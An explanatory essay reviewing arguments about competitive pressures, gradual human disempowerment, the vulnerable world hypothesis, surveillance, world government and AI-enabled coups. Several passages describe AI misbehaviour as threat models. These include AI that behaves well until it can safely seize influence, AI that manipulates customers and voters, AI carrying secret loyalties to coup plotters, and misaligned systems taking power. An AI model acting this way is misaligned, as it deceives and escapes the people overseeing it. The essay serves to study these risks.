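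A group can also keep growing in number while its share of the population shrinks. If the original group grows by 1% a year and its rivals by 3%, the original group is about ten times its starting size when the rivals catch up. Bostrom would still call the long-run result a disaster, because the fast growers take space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better use. Someone who mainly wants good lives to continue might find it acceptable.

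The calculation also assumes that nobody switches groups. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and averaged nine children per woman. Whether such a group takes over depends on how many of its children stay. In the example above, if 1% of the fast growers adopted the slower way of life each year, the slower group's share would level off at half. If 2% did, the slower group would always keep its majority. An attractive way of life can therefore survive a disadvantage in growth, as long as members of faster-growing groups can choose it.

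### From reproduction to ordinary business

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, finds the same pattern in competition that doesn't involve reproduction. When people compete for one thing, anyone who sacrifices another value to get more of it gains an advantage, and the others must do the same or fail. Fishermen who limit their catch, for instance, lose fish to those who don't. Alexander takes the name Moloch, an ancient god, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for systems that everyone hates but nobody can stop. These systems spread through imitation and bankruptcy instead of the births and deaths in Bostrom's version, so the process could happen within a few years and among ordinary humans.

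The essay lists four things that have held such traps back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of them, and hopes for a single power, the Gardener, that would protect human values from competition. The argument is less general than it sounds, because competition can improve something people value when buyers can see it and rivals can't compete by cutting prices, as the English hospital reforms showed. Competition removes values that don't help anyone win, and rules can change which values those are.

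Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why AI might make matters worse. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help that voter decide wisely, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI systems take over more work, measurable goals could displace the goals people actually care about. Companies would raise profits by manipulating their customers. Investors would own shares in thriving companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had some influence. A state that tried to stop this would fall behind economically and militarily. All of this could happen without humans dying out, as their intentions gradually lost influence.

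Christiano also thinks the gradual loss could end in a sudden collapse. Training favors systems that perform well, and an AI system that seeks influence would benefit from performing well until it could safely stop. Such systems might cooperate for years and then fail together during a war or a major cyberattack, when people could no longer recover.

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario called the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, faster than regulators or their own boards can follow. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, so harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland,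 drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being left behind, but the story ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Fixing or closing one company would leave the competitive pressure in place, much as restraint by a single lab achieves little in Gan's model.

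The story is weakest where Critch assumes that the companies' goals have drifted away from what their owners want. A company that faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as thoroughly and trade just as fast, but it would have no obvious reason to use up the air they breathe. It might still do so if each company caused only a tiny part of the damage, but that is an ordinary pollution problem, which governments have sometimes solved. The production web scenario therefore requires either misaligned AI or governments too weak to regulate. Critch makes weak regulation more plausible by adding that countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.

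### Natural selection among AI systems

In Critch's story, competition selects among companies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection isn't limited to living things. It occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy the successful designs. AI systems could also go through many generations in the span of one human generation.

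The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it says that

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents not to break the law and others telling them only not to get caught. Suppose that half the agents follow each rule, and that the law-abiding kind leave 100 copies each while the others leave 110, because they have more ways to succeed. The less scrupulous kind rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation and to 72% in ten.

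Law-abiding agents would spread if buyers avoided unscrupulous ones or courts fined the companies that used them, because the covariance in the same equation would then be negative. Similarly, farmers have bred tame animals for thousands of years by choosing which ones reproduce. So the three conditions establish that selection will happen among AI systems, but not that it will favour bad ones. Hendrycks replies that selection can also favour systems that merely appear useful, and that humans will do less of the choosing as AI systems design their successors. The New York emissions tests support this worry by showing that buyers sometimes choose the product that harms other people.

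In this argument, "selfish" means any behaviour that spreads an AI system's traits at the expense of others, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. Such a system may have done exactly what its developers asked. In cases like this, the pressure comes from developers and customers, who could in principle ask for something else.

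### When institutions no longer need people

A more recent version of the argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), does not assume that AI is selfish. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies have therefore had to attract workers and sell things that people want. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, companies could depend less on people as workers and as customers.

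States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and obedience. Governments that needed educated workers and willing armies had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. A state funded by taxes on automated companies and policed by machines could answer to its citizens even less, since even dictators have so far needed people to carry out their orders. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually declined with them. But machines could keep spreading an idea even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

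Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the world, and most economic activity comes to serve purposes that mean nothing to them. In the absolute form, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines use these resources more profitably. Competition drives both forms, because a company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses to one that doesn't, and a country that doesn't automate becomes poorer and weaker than its rivals.

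One loss could also cause another. If a government taxed AI profits and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, it would solve an economic problem, but those people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

This account implies that competition has often been good for ordinary people. Rival states educated their citizens partly to keep up with each other. Kulveit and colleagues quote a general rule from a study of competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". So far, treating people well has often been effective. If AI changed that, competition could start to harm people even without becoming fiercer.

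### Would the winners' lives be worth living?

Even if the most efficient minds take over, they may not be empty or miserable. Animals and people devote many resources to things with no direct use, such as peacocks' tails, parties and poetry, because a display that takes many resources is hard to fake and so signals health, wealth or talent. Future minds might keep art and humour for the same reason.

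Bostrom doubts that display would preserve much of what people value. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities using fewer resources than a display would, much as lenders rely on bank statements rather than expensive watches. Some displays also have no value in themselves. For example, in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth. These replies make display an unreliable safeguard, but they don't show that joyless minds would win.

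The outsourcing scenario has a different weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Separate modules may work badly together. Companies employ permanent staff for a similar reason, since hiring a stranger for every task would be slow and expensive. The most efficient arrangement might be a whole mind much like a human one. Nobody knows whether a mind could do everything humans do without being conscious, so it is hard to estimate how likely the scenario is.

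The economist Robin Hanson argues that a fiercely competitive future could be good. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human minds, or "ems", most of them copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Competition pushes their wages close to subsistence, and they work most of the time. Hanson still expects most of them to find their lives worth living. They would not suffer hunger or disease, they would be copied from people who liked their work, and contented workers tend to be productive. He has also pointed out that most humans in history lived near subsistence, and that few seem to have thought their lives not worth living.

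Hanson's ems stay recognisably human because he assumes people can copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Once people could redesign them, Bostrom's modules would become possible, and Hanson suggests that the age of ems might last only a year or two of calendar time. How good that age would be also depends on population ethics. If there were a thousand times as many minds, each with a life a hundredth as good as a good human life today, total welfare would be ten times as high. Someone who judges a world by its total welfare might welcome that, but someone who cares about how well each life goes would not.

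Hanson's later work also warns about too little competition. According to Kulveit and colleagues, he fears that cultures now drift into harmful habits because competition no longer eliminates the ones that serve people badly. A singleton would weaken this check further because it would have no successful neighbour to learn from.

### Keeping one's values while competing

A competitor with good values might copy whatever works. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a type of proof in game theory, and discussed it in a 2019 post of that name. If an AI system with alien goals can gain influence by saving, investing and building factories, a group of people with equally capable AI can do the same, keep its share of the world, and then use that share for what it values. Carl Shulman argued similarly in 2012 that space colonists who plan to create happy lives later can spread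 almost as fast as those who care only about spreading.

Patience helps most if the competition ends. In the earlier example, the original way of life still has 93% of the population after a century. If all the available resources had secure owners by then, its share would have fallen by only 6 percentage points, and its followers could live as they pleased from then on. They could lose even less by postponing the parts of their way of life that put them at a competitive disadvantage until the competition was over.

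People cannot postpone being conscious, but they can own unconscious machines and live on the income from them. Bostrom accepts that such machines could leave conscious beings better off. The threat comes from machines that take over the resources conscious beings live on, so much depends on who owns the machines and resources and whether they can keep them.

He gives several reasons why ownership may fail. Powerful rivals could steal from the owners or lobby governments for favourable laws. The owners' values could change over many generations, or they might suppress their pleasures for so long that they lost them. Uploads could guard against this by giving a trusted copy the power to reverse changes that their earlier selves would have rejected. But even people who wanted conscious life to flourish in the distant future might leave others to contribute, because their own contribution would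 make almost no difference.

Strategy-stealing also fails if rivals have moves that people can't copy. Aligned AI may be harder to build than AI with simple goals. A machine can threaten to make the planet uninhabitable, which people can't easily copy because they have to live there. Above all, strategy-stealing requires people to be patient. Most people have never tried to maximise their descendants' share of the universe, and it's unlikely that they would all start.

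### Whether owners and voters could refuse

The review *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) objects that Kulveit and colleagues never explain how people would lose their property. Workers would lose their wages, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, competition among their many copies would keep those wages low, and governments could tax those wages heavily. An owner who wants to compete has to let AI systems make decisions quickly, but doesn't have to let them keep the profits. As long as humans had most of the money, they would remain the main customers for goods and culture.

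According to the same review, it is hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were truthful and aligned. There are only a few dozen such people, they deal with each other repeatedly, and their AI systems would warn them of the threat. The review's guess is therefore that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. Critch is far more pessimistic. According to Kulveit and colleagues, in 2024 he put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%, on top of other risks. Neither number comes from a model, and the wide gap between them reflects how little is known about the risk.

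Even if this objection is right, most people would still lose power. A world controlled by a few hundred owners and officials would be an enforced dystopia for everyone else, or at best a benevolent one that they couldn't change. The owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

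The review also presents a scenario meant to make the best case for the view it criticises. About 20 leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems. Customers choose AI that flatters them, and people who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it. Those who stay cautious own a little less each year. Coordination among a few leaders would not be enough to stop this, because the pressure would come from millions of ordinary choices.

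People would have less power to act as time went on, though the slow pace might let them deal with problems as they appeared, with AI to help them. A strike works only while employers need workers, and a government that can automate its police has less to fear from protest. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that solving alignment would not be enough to prevent this loss of power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi similarly calls it the baseline scenario even with aligned AI. Waiting for better evidence is sensible only if people's votes, jobs and property still give them influence when the evidence arrives.

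The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist much sooner. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. People react to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than the textile and farm workers were. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI exists.

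The historical examples support the prediction of conflict better than the hope that resistance would succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters had more success, but the studios they bargained with still needed their scripts.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions and would adopt AI at different speeds. Europe's stronger protection for workers might spare it the worst effects. That would disprove the idea that competition leaves no choice and give other countries an example to copy. But Bostrom's argument about rival powers applies to Europe too. If protection reduced a region's growth by 2 percentage points a year, its economy would be about 37% of the size of its rivals' after 50 years,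 assuming they started out equal. Europeans might still be rich by today's standards and think the protection worthwhile, as long as their stronger rivals left them alone.

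## Dangerous discoveries and the power needed to prevent them

A region that opted out of the competition would still be affected by its rivals' discoveries. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) asks whether some possible inventions are so dangerous that a world organised like ours would almost certainly not survive them. It concludes that protecting against such inventions in general would require far stronger policing and effective global governance. Others think that a power able to provide this protection would be at least as dangerous as the inventions.

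### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, like nuclear weapons. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

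Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when national security is at stake. And motives vary widely, so that many actors pursue their own interests and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

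Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Even a small yearly chance of drawing a black ball adds up. If it is 0.1%, the chance of drawing one within 500 years is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. *The Time of Perils* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed the same in every century, the total risk over a thousand years would be 84%.

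These totals assume that the yearly risk never falls. If the 0.1% chance instead shrank by 1% of itself every year, perhaps because protective technologies improved, the total would stay below 10% however long civilisation lasted. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep reducing the yearly risk.

Slower technological development would by itself only postpone a catastrophic discovery, because the risk depends on which discoveries are made, not on how quickly. Bostrom therefore recommends differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, because it could make bomb material easier to produce and would reduce the price of nuclear power only slightly. This approach requires some idea of which technologies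 are dangerous before anyone develops them.

### Which dangers come from rivalry

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, and only some of them involve rivals.

Bostrom calls the first "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that, instead, anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would still have refused to blow up a city, but among billions of people, hundreds might have done it without needing to work together. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability.

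In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attracted more than 10,000 recruits and whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. He quotes a historian who says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, although the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give groups like this the competence they lacked. Safeguards in one company's AI would not be enough to stop them if others released systems without safeguards.

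This danger can exist without competition. Even if the world had only one AI project and managed it carefully, its research might reveal a weapon that anyone could build at home, and a murderous individual could then use it. But competition could bring the discovery forward or spread the tools more widely, which would leave less time to prepare.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and the rivalry between the superpowers would have given each a reason to strike for fear that the other would.

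Rivalry can also make people accept a risk of accidental disaster. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and it would have taken ten more years to find out whether the danger was real. They would have wanted the world to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler wouldn't wait. Bostrom says a race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of vulnerability.

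A Type-2b vulnerability involves a great many people who each do a little damage. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary emissions might warm the world by 15 or 20°C. Each person would gain by leaving the sacrifices of cutting emissions to others, even though nobody would be racing.

The remaining type, Type-0, is an accident that nobody could reasonably have expected. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but experts make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 million. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead too.

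| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Would a world without rivalry still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easily made nuclear weapons | Yes, unless it could stop individuals or avoid the discovery |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that goes unpunished | Mostly not |
| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Less so, if it could make everyone limit the damage |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | Yes |

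The hypothesis therefore supports controlling technology more strongly than it supports blaming competition. An agreement that ended the AI race would deal with a Type-2a danger but do much less about a weapon that anyone could make from household materials.

### What protection would require

Bostrom largely rejects two gentler remedies. Stopping all technological development would mean permanent stagnation. Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 dangers, because even a few people intent on mass destruction might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this risk by only about 5 or 10%.

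The reason is that nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take one or thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of four ranges, each ten times as high as the one before. Halving the number of people willing to do it moves that number only about a third of the way down one range on a logarithmic scale, so it prevents disaster in about 7.5% of the possible cases.

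That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

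False alarms could be a bigger problem than the price. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would flag 8 million, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people to catch one plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate no higher than one in ten thousand.

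Domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking each other, and could make matters worse, because governments that control their citizens well can also tax and conscript them for war. Type-2a dangers therefore need global governance. A global institution could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors wherever necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own to deter cheating. It would also have to make every country police its own population, because one country's refusal, even one based on a constitutional right to privacy, could expose everyone to an engineered pandemic.

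Bostrom doubts that governments could build the necessary surveillance system after a danger appeared. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, while a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within hours. The world might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because whoever later took control could use the system immediately. Engineers could make abuse harder by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also suggests that building the system carefully in advance might keep governments from building a worse one in a panic.

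The usual alternative is to let people innovate and deal with problems as they arise. Nielsen thinks this has worked for thousands of technologies and will keep working in the short term, but could fail if a dangerous discovery came too suddenly for institutions to adapt. Sometimes people recognise a danger early enough to avoid it. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, recently abandoned the work after concluding that immune systems might not recognise them. They did this without a world government, though they were not in a military or commercial race.

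Narrower measures that don't require watching everyone would also help. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises him for offering global surveillance as a universal antidote, but a reader replied that he also discusses its dangers. Bostrom says his argument is a reason for strong surveillance and global governance, but does not settle whether they would be desirable overall.

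### Why twentieth-century tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that such power could itself cause a global catastrophe. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is about totalitarian governments, which try to remake human behaviour and control nearly every part of life. In the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. None of the main ones stayed in its most extreme form for very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

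He thinks it was largely luck. Bad government did not bring these regimes down. Stalin and Mao were very secure while their policies starved millions, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. The main weakness was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Maoism, and Gorbachev's reforms ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

According to Caplan, later leaders softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Party officials were especially likely to travel and notice this. A regime could cut off contact to keep its future leaders loyal, but then it would miss out on foreign ideas, and more advanced neighbours might eventually overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because its leaders would have no other country to envy, and it could stagnate without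 falling behind.

Under a world government, people harmed by its policies also couldn't "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out. Supporters think the sacrifice could be much smaller. The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asks whether people would rather give up sovereignty over their freezers, which an inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan replies that Wright considers only the best case.

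In this account, rivalry between states protects freedom only if some of them are free. Caplan notes that Orwell's three totalitarian superstates could last, because none would make the others look bad and each could use its enemies to keep its people loyal. A world of competing tyrannies might be nearly as hard to escape as a single worldwide tyranny.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes an estimate from his chapter of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He describes the 5% as guesswork, and he has little evidence, since he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The 25% also covers worlds united by conquest, so it probably overstates the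 danger of a federation that countries joined freely.

### From a central project to permanent rule

Caplan wrote before anyone had AI that could replace the soldiers and officials even dictators depend on. If countries ended an AI race by putting all the most advanced work into one joint project, the project's leaders would have to get through several stages to become permanent rulers.

A small group trying to seize power would first need abilities that nobody else had. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identify exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three main dangers. The group could use huge numbers of AI workers for strategy, hacking or weapons development, while everyone else had weaker systems and perhaps didn't know what the group had. A central project could create this gap by removing competitors that might have similar systems.

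The AI would also have to obey the group. AI systems might openly obey the head of the project or of the government, or they might have secret loyalties that their developers had instilled during training. AI that designed later systems could pass these loyalties on to them. Making AI obedient to its developers would therefore not prevent a coup, and could help one succeed unless the AI also refused illegal orders.

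The group would then have to take over a state, perhaps with little open violence. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* describes how a head of government might take control in ambiguous steps, so that officials who objected would risk their careers over something that might be legal. By the time the aim was clear, it might be too late to change the outcome. A long democratic history offers only some protection, since Chile was a stable democracy until its coup in 1973.

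Next, the group would need to stop other countries from intervening. An international project might already have ensured this if its members had given up their own advanced AI or handed over the means to enforce the ban. Otherwise, the group would need a large military or economic lead.

The last stage would be to make their rule permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this might work. Digital systems can keep many copies of a detailed set of goals and compare the copies to correct errors. A ruler could have AI apply those goals in new situations and check that its successors do the same. The ruler's death would then no longer threaten the regime, and no reformer like Khrushchev or Gorbachev would take over. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up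 and let it defend itself.

Their argument is about what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Error correction can preserve instructions, but the first rulers would still have to write instructions that did what they wanted in circumstances they had never imagined.

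*Stable totalitarianism* considers the problem somewhat less pressing than the most urgent global risks because it would require several unlikely steps. If each of the five stages above had a 50% chance of success, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. But the stages are not independent, because a group with exclusive access to superintelligence would find each later stage easier. The leaders of a central project might also complete the first stage as soon as the project opened.

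A human coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI with a great deal of power and could hardly ask other people to monitor it. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself. So part of the tyranny risk from a central project is also a risk of catastrophe.

### The fight over who steers

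Trying to steer technological development could cause a disaster before any project or world authority existed to do it. *Who's Driving?* (2025) calls this the "steering wheel problem", after passengers who crash a car by fighting over the wheel. It argues that the struggle to control advanced AI may be a greater near-term danger than misaligned AI.

Central control could make this struggle fiercer by increasing the reward for winning. A company that loses an ordinary race can usually keep selling products, but a country that loses control of the only permitted superintelligence project might lose its independence for good. A country facing that risk would have reason to sabotage the project, build a secret rival or attack while it still could. In Gan and Polborn's models, racing becomes more dangerous as the winner's advantage grows, and a contest to run the world's only project could give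 the winner a larger advantage than any other race.

Cooperation might still be stable if each member gained more as others joined. *Who's Driving?* predicts that shared investments in safety would work this way, and suggests that developers register projects in advance, share technical infrastructure and set up automatic deterrence against cheating. Automatic deterrence could itself start the conflict it was meant to prevent if it responded to a false alarm.

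How much this counts against steering depends on the kind of steering proposed. Governments have less reason to fight over an agreement to limit AI training runs than over a permanent world authority, because they can withdraw from the agreement. The option to withdraw makes the agreement weaker but joining less frightening.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Steering can therefore make one terrible outcome less likely and another more likely. If C is the probability of catastrophe, T the probability of lasting tyranny, and L how bad each outcome would be, steering helps only if

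(C under competition − C under steering) × L(catastrophe) > (T under steering − T under competition) × L(tyranny)

The left side is the catastrophe risk that steering removes, minus any risk of disaster from the fight to establish it. The right side is the tyranny risk that steering adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12% and raises the risk of tyranny from 4% to 9%. Steering then helps unless tyranny is at least 1.6 times as bad as catastrophe, because it removes 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk and adds 5 of tyranny risk. If the fight over control added 4 points of catastrophe risk, steering would remove only 4 points overall, and it would no longer be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad.

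Caplan's estimates set a much higher bar for world government. He puts the risk of lasting global totalitarianism at 25% under a world government and 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall. If totalitarianism and catastrophe were equally bad, a world government would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who accepted these figures and put the total risk of catastrophe at 10% would have to reject world government, even if it were sure to prevent every catastrophe. They could still support a common rule that left countries independent.

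People will also disagree about how bad each outcome is. Extinction is permanent, and many people would rather live under a harsh government than have humanity die out. But Bostrom also counts a disaster that kills 15% of humanity as devastation. The survivors might recover from that, so a permanent tyranny could be far worse in the long run. An argument for risking permanent tyranny to avoid extinction therefore does not automatically justify risking it to avoid a lesser disaster.

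The risks of steering and of not steering both accumulate over time. If a world authority had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of that happening within 500 years would be 39%. The same is true of finding a black ball, if the world kept drawing from the urn with the same annual risk. Steering that ended once the danger had passed would avoid much of the risk of tyranny, although governments often keep emergency powers for longer than they promised.

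### Steering without a single ruler

The trade-off is less severe if steering the technology does not require putting anyone in charge of it. Under a common rule, separate companies would still own their AI, so no group would automatically have exclusive access to the best systems. A regulator that wanted to seize power would not have a superintelligence to help it. But somebody would need to enforce the rule, and inspectors who could enter any laboratory could favour a government's friends or steal secrets for that government. A common rule for AI companies would also be less useful if the danger were a weapon anyone could make.

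A central project can also divide power internally. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to advanced systems. A project could also require representatives of different countries to approve its most dangerous actions, much like Bostrom's idea for surveillance. These safeguards work best if the institutions and representatives involved have different interests and their own technical experts. If they all relied on the same AI for advice, a secret loyalty in that system might defeat all the safeguards at once.

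In the comments on a post by Caplan for Econlib (2005), one reader argued that a planned world federation could balance its institutions from the start, and that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Another replied that governments often ignore their constitutions already and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. A despot could also use internal opponents or an invented threat as the excuse, so the absence of other countries offers less protection than the first reader hoped.

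Mutual verification would let rivals check each other without obeying the same government. It suits Type-2a dangers best, because few actors are involved and they may need large facilities that inspectors can find. It could do little about a weapon made from glass and a battery. Countries would also need a way to respond to cheating, and if a few months of secret work could bring a decisive lead, the other side might see no response short of an attack. The limits would therefore have to be strict enough that a cheater could not win before the others caught up.

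Defenders of a central project also reply that a race may end with one winner ruling everyone, so the project should be compared with a world where somebody may gain the same power without having agreed to any limits on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a race has a 40% chance of producing a dominant winner, and that such a winner has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyrant. The risk of tyranny from racing is then 10%. A central project that is certain to become dominant would match that risk if its own chance of turning tyrannical were 10%, which is 60% lower than a dominant race winner's.

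A shared project with good safeguards might manage that, but one government's national project probably would not, because it could closely resemble a race winner. The comparison also depends on how often races produce a dominant winner. If several developers stay within a few months of each other, each may be able to expose or resist a takeover by another.

Close competition is also dangerous, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues the leading developer can take full precautions only if it is far ahead. But a large lead would also give that developer the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. A shared limit on the speed of development could let closely matched developers be careful without any of them pulling far ahead, as long as they could detect cheating in time.

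## Whether planners can foresee and direct a technology

Somebody would have to choose that speed limit, decide which systems it covers and revise it as the technology changes. Even planners who would never abuse their power could make these choices badly. Critics have long argued that they usually would, because nobody knows enough about a new technology to direct it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

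The best-known version of this objection is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

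Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, so a safety board would probably have welcomed them. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then, people all over the world relied on CFCs in fridges, air conditioners and foam.

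Companies face this dilemma as much as governments do, since the chemists who sold CFCs knew no more about the ozone layer than a planner would have. Competition can make the problem worse by shortening the time between a technology's first use and everyone depending on it. The dilemma limits what steering can achieve, but that doesn't mean competition does better.

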